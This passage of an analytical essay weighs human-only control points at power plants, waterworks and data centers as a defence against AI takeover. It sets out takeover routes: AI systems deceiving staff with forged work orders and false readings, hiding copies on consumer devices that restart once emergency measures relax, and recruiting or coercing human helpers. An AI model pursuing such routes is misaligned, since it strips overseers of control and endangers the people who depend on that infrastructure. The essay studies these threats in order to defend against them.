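| The same barriers, and they also make people harder to deceive | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 years |
| All four rates fall by nine-tenths | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 years |

Cutting the rate of loss through the network by 90% extends average custody from 1 year to only 1.8 years, because the other routes stay open. Even a perfect network barrier would extend it to only 2 years. The 90% cut still raises the chance that humans have custody after one year from 37% to 58%. Routes through people and voluntary handover would then each account for 36% of losses, so an owner should spend any additional money on those two.

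The third and fourth rows show what happens if the routes are linked. An AI system that can't get into the network may try harder to win over the staff. Or it may need network access to deceive them, by finding their schedules, forging work orders and falsifying readings, in which case one barrier slows both routes.

The rates could also rise together as AI improves. If all four doubled every year, cutting the network rate would delay the median loss of custody by about 4 months, compared with 7 months if the rates stayed constant.

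In the model, every loss is permanent. If people could retake a site, as Gruetzemacher hopes, a control point that helped them do so would be worth more than the table suggests.

### Competition between owners

Voluntary handover may be harder to prevent than any other loss of custody. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by MIRI, argues that AI systems won't need to seize infrastructure because people will give it to them. MIRI is a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and the essay presents its author's own view. It compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that checks every recommendation. The other follows the recommendations blindly, makes many more trades and earns far more money.

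Steffenson sees a similar incentive in energy and water, where connecting equipment is cheap and the value of resilience is hard to measure before an emergency. Owners who keep handwheels and night crews pay for them every year.

The comparison with trading is limited. A city's water utility usually has no competitor that could take its customers, though its regulator may object to the cost. A law can also impose the same cost on every owner, as the US requirement for lockable isolating devices has done since 1990. Data centers are a harder case, because owners could put them in a country that doesn't require expensive barriers.

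Whether new infrastructure includes human-only control points may matter even more than whether owners remove existing ones. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI and robots could accelerate industrial growth, many routes to a takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. If AI companies built their own power plants without such control points, the handwheels at older plants would give people little leverage over those companies.

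### Shutting down what people depend on

People may be unwilling to use their power to stop AI systems. MIRI's essay notes that the 2003 blackout in the northeastern US lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and caused as many as 90 deaths. It also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered a two-minute nationwide power cut in his honor. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A government that wanted a much longer blackout would first have to convince people that the threat was real.

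Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread emergency power shutdown would probably harm billions of people, and he would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control. He proposes planning for food, medicines and backup power during a shutdown, so that leaders could bring themselves to order one. These preparations would also make the threat of a shutdown more believable to an AI system.

The harm depends heavily on where people intervene. Shutting down the regional grid cuts off a city's water, but opening the rack breakers in a data center that hosts a hostile system doesn't. The objection is therefore strong against a general blackout and much weaker against control points close to the computers, as long as hospitals and utilities can do without whatever else those computers run.

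Gruetzemacher also wants automatic shutdown mechanisms to disconnect if someone tampers with them. That is sensible for a data center, but at a waterworks it would give an attacker an easy way to stop the pumps.

### Sabotage, copies and false readings

An AI system doesn't need custody of a plant to disable it, and being able to shut equipment down doesn't protect against an attacker trying to do the same. Hardwired protection and manual operation can limit the damage and shorten the outage, but neither guarantees that the plant keeps running, so the objection largely stands on this point.

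The system might also be running somewhere else. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices before people shut it down, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program infers from the news that people are relaxing their emergency measures, it restarts the system across those devices. He concedes that the system might then run very slowly. Cutting the power to its data center would still deprive it of its fastest computers, which could give people time to search for the hidden pieces, but would not stop it from running in a second data center abroad.

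False readings can defeat even a perfect control point, because people use it only when they see a reason to. Gauges and alarms with their own wiring are a fairly cheap safeguard, but they measure only physical conditions. An AI system could run a city's pumps well while preparing to use them against the city, and a pressure gauge would show no problem until the water stopped flowing. By then it might be too late to negotiate.

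### Bargaining with several AI systems

People might have more influence if several AI systems competed with one another and each needed power plants that people controlled. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an older essay on transformative AI, points out that AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run, so a system that killed everyone would soon lose power.

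Suppose two rival systems, A and B, run in separate data centers. If people cut off A's power, B gains an advantage. Each system therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who supply its power, and perhaps to warn them about the other. If only a superintelligence can stop another one, people could also offer a system electricity in return for its protection.

The bargaining value of the veto has a ceiling:

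most that A would concede = the smaller of (A's loss without the plant, A's cost of replacing it)

Suppose A would lose 100 units of whatever it values if it lost the plant, and would have to give up 30 to build its own generators in time. A would then concede no more than 30, and nothing once the generators were running. If people would lose 50 by cutting A off, A might also doubt that they would carry out the threat to gain 30. And it has no reason to concede anything unless it expects people to restore the power afterwards.

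A veto also requires cooperation among the people who hold it. If A could run on the output of any one of ten plants, all ten owners would have to refuse. If each owner were 90% likely to refuse, independently of the others, all ten would refuse only 35% of the time. If A needed all ten plants, one refusal would be enough to stop it, and at least one owner would almost certainly refuse.

Rivalry between AI systems could break up this cooperation. System A might promise one town cheap goods in exchange for steady power, while system B pays another town to cut A off. Owners in different countries might take different sides. The two systems could also agree to share the plants and stop competing for human support.

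Governments face a related credibility problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposal for rival states to deter each other from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to disable each other's projects. It argues that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. People who already control a plant's breakers can carry out a threat to cut power much more easily, but they would have to know which AI system the plant was supplying.

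A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* assumed that a strong enough AI system would bargain well enough to get more or less what it wanted. If so, people could keep every control point and still lose custody, because the system would decide whom the plants served.

### When AI systems could do without people

The veto stops working once AI systems can provide their own power and labor. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, proposes defining that point as when a population of AI systems could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. The systems would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants they depend on, and the robots that maintain them. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

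Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the intelligence that controls them, which she expects to improve quickly. Lee stresses hardware problems, such as hands that lack a human sense of touch and joints that wear out after a week. He also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of chip workers in Taiwan. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

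Lee's best evidence is that delivery robots and driverless taxis spread slowly after they seemed ready. This is good evidence about businesses that have to earn a profit on each robot, but weaker evidence about an AI industry that urgently needs more chips.

The number of people AI systems still need may matter more for bargaining than the date when they need nobody. Cotra guesses that they need tens of millions today. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A system that needed 1,000 helpers would have to win over only one person in 8 million worldwide. If the number halved every year, it would take about 13 years to fall from ten million to a thousand.

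Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks are scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone on site even if robots do 99% of the work. His argument also supports human-only control points, since each one is another place where somebody has to be present. But he accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI system's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them.

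Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers a scale for this decline. She calls the first stage "adequacy", when AI systems can barely keep a sector going without people. Before then, production stops if all the people leave. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people. At "supremacy", production would rise if the people left. In chip and electricity production, a strike by all human workers might still hurt the AI systems at parity, but it would help them at supremacy.

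Human control of power plants could delay the first stage. Cotra notes that AI systems capable of sustaining themselves might still struggle to do so if people built and maintained the plants. She expects companies to automate this work soon after it becomes possible, because production would be faster and cheaper. She also thinks AI systems could take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks, so human labor would not guarantee human custody even before AI systems became self-sufficient.

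### What the barriers would cost

Manual control costs something every day, whereas its benefit depends on an event that may never happen. Suppose remote switching lets a utility end 1,000 outages a year in 2 minutes each, and crews would need an hour. If each outage affects 500 customers, giving up remote switching costs

1,000 × 500 × 58/60 ≈ 483,000 customer-hours a year

An attack that left a million customers without power for two days would cause 48 million customer-hours of outage. The manual equipment would have to prevent one such attack about every 100 years to break even. These numbers are illustrative too, and they leave out the value of keeping custody, which nobody can express in customer-hours.

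Owners can avoid most of this cost by keeping remote control for everyday use and adding a hand-operated override. But the override protects a site only after someone has gone there and used it. A utility could reserve permanent manual control for the few breakers whose misuse would do the most harm.

Slower switching can lead to deaths in an emergency, such as when a hospital's backup generator fails, but automation does not always respond better. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that designers typically build autonomous systems for uncertainty they can model statistically, while real crises bring cascading failures that those models don't cover. It favors combining limited autonomy with human judgment. That supports leaving routine faults to software and keeping people able to take over in unfamiliar situations.

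Physical control points also give power to the people who can operate them. A government could use them to black out a rebellious city, and a plant's staff could use them in a dispute over pay. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* recommends giving fewer people access. That leaves an AI system fewer people to approach, but makes each of them more powerful and more worth corrupting. The danger from concentrated power could persist after an emergency, and Gruetzemacher considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power.

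One safeguard is to divide the authority to restart a plant among its owner, the city and a regulator. If each were available and willing 95% of the time, independently of the others, a plant that needed all three could restart promptly on only 86% of attempts. Requiring any two would raise this to 99%, but two could then restart the plant over the third's objection.
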